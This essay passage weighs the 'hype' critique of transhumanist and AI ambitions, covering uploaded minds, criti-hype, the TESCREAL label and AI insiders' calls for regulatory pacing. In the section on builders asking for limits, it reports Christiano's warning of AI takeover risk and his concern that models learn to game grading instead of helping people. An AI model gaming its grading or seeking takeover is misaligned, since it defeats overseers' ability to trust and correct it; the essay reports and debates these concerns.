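In *More Everything Forever*, the science journalist Adam Becker (2025) similarly argues that the billionaires' plans for superintelligence, space colonies and eternal life treat every human problem as a technical one. The plans also promise the endless growth that suits technology companies, and an escape from all limits, including death. This would explain why the same few people fund rockets, AI and research on ageing, which have little in common as engineering.

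### Who would own an uploaded mind?

Torres asks who would own the computers that run uploaded minds, and is sure billionaires would never let the masses join them. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) also doubts that the technology industry would share its gains with all humanity.

The prediction that most people would be shut out is doubtful, because companies often make more money by selling to everybody, as phone-makers do. The question about ownership is harder to answer, because an upload would exist only while somebody ran the hardware and paid for the electricity. People who uploaded themselves to escape death would depend on whoever controlled the machine, who could pause, copy or alter them, or threaten to switch them off unless they paid more.

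Implant users already depend on companies, though they have much less to lose than someone with an artificial layer of cortex would. Second Sight, an American firm, made an artificial retina that gave more than 350 blind people a limited form of sight. The firm then stopped supporting the device and nearly went out of business in 2020. In 2022, *IEEE Spectrum* reported that users could no longer rely on getting their implants repaired.

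### When critics believe the sales pitch

Torres also warns that uploaded minds would share so much that everyone would merge into one hive mind. This warning assumes that uploading would work. Kurzweil might have made much the same prediction but welcomed the outcome.

In 2021, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, used the term "criti-hype" for criticism that, as quoted in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, is "parasitic upon" hype and may even inflate it. The post also mentions the "mind-control ray", the novelist Cory Doctorow's name for Meta's claim that it has amazing powers to make people buy things. Investors like this claim, and critics who warn the public about the mind-control ray give the company free advertising by repeating it.

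Nordmann had made a similar complaint about opponents of human enhancement, whose long arguments against it made it seem closer. Critics can avoid this by starting from existing technology. They can ask who will maintain an implant in ten years' time, for example, which requires no assumptions about uploading.

Critics can also make the opposite mistake and treat a technology as harmless because its promoters exaggerate. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* argues that nearly all of AI's problems would remain without the hype. One of its examples is political propaganda, which AI can mass-produce because it doesn't have to be true. Critics who call AI useless will find it hard to explain this danger.

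### Does the TESCREAL label fit?

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan agrees that the label helps outsiders see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley rarely state. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, for example, both expect AI to shape the future and think that human minds are not unique. Brennan compares them to American Democrats and Republicans, who a medieval peasant would notice have much in common, such as the belief that citizens should choose their leaders by voting.

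But the two men want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone. Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths of those it could have saved. He takes the same step from "if" to "then" that Nordmann criticised in arguments about ageing. Brennan points out that Torres, like Yudkowsky, supports a moratorium on AI research. The label therefore groups Yudkowsky with Andreessen even though Yudkowsky agrees with Torres on the most urgent practical question.

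Many people also accept only part of the bundle. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting anyone to become posthuman. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone working towards AGI shares these ideologies, which makes it harder to say how much the ideologies explain. An engineer may work on AI because the pay is good and the problems are interesting.

The link to eugenics is also limited as evidence against the forecast. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which scientists rightly still use. Rejecting a forecast because of Huxley's politics would be the same mistake as rejecting it because it sounds religious. The history is more relevant to values, because first-wave eugenicists show how badly decisions about what counts as an improvement can go. People who propose to improve humanity should say who would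 make those decisions.

Self-interest doesn't refute a claim either. A drug company profits if doctors believe in its drug, so doctors sensibly ask for trials rather than assume the drug is useless.

### Builders who ask for limits

Many people who profit from AI have stressed its dangers more than its benefits, which one would not expect if talk of superhuman AI were only a way to raise money. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

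Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026 and proposed legislation that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

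Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, went further, telling an audience in Toronto there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reports in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He worries that training rewards AI for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

Altman joined in on 6 December, describing humanity as "on the eve of the singularity", Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. He was not very confident that AI could improve itself without limits and leave people unharmed. He wanted governments to restrict how intelligent AI may become relative to people, so that people can still understand it. He admitted that this was hard to accept for a "natural-born tech accelerationist".

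Critics answer that warnings of danger also promote the product, because a product that could end the world must be very impressive. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, introduces such warnings as something people say "when they're selling something". Andreessen made a related accusation from the other side in 2023. Fisher and Severini recount that he suspected some alarmed chief executives of wanting regulations to protect them from start-ups and open-source rivals. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

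One way to judge a warning is to ask what the person giving it stands to lose. Amodei's waiting period would slow his own company's releases. If a company would otherwise introduce a much stronger model every six months, waiting 60 to 90 days each time would reduce the number in three years from six to about four. But the rule would also bind its rivals, and a large company can afford outside testing more easily than a small one. A worried executive would propose this plan, and the self-interested executive Andreessen describes would propose roughly the same one. Lawmakers don't need to know which kind of executive Amodei is, because they can ask whether outside testing would make AI safer.

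Advertising is a less convincing explanation for other people's warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research made much of modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 over his fears about AI. Employees who sign a public letter may annoy their managers and, if they own shares, may lose money from the slowdown they ask for. Signing a letter is still a fairly small sacrifice, and sincere people can be mistaken. But the warnings are evidence of what insiders believe, and these insiders have seen the systems they are talking about. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the US Congress in 2024 that people in policy circles often dismissed AGI as a "marketing ploy" while engineers at the big companies were pursuing it in earnest.

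Altman's interview fits the hype account better. He predicted nanobots, space elevators and the end of the common cold, apparently without dates. In July he had said that the world was already in the singularity, but in December he said it would come the following day. He also said that the limit on AI need not last forever, "because I think people will get smarter". Sanders does not report how he expects this to happen. Altman has helped to found a company that might try to make people more intelligent. If it succeeded, and regulators tied the permitted intelligence of AI to that of people, the company would become extremely valuable.

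### Where the hype account works, and where it stops

The account explains well why promoters prefer large, vague promises, why a missed deadline seldom ends a research programme, and why a founder can gain from a device that never reaches a patient. It applies to the human–machine merger, where companies have to raise money for years before they have anything to sell. It applies less well to AI, which already has paying customers and does work that outsiders can check.

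But people exaggerate technologies that succeed as well as those that fail. In 1846, at the height of Britain's railway mania, Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of new line. Companies never built roughly a third of it, and many investors lost their savings, but railways still transformed the country. A critic who uses hype as evidence against a technology would have to show that promoters exaggerate more about technologies that fail. None of the critics discussed here has made that comparison.

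Investors in 1846 could ride a working train before they bought railway shares, an advantage that backers of human–machine merger don't have today.
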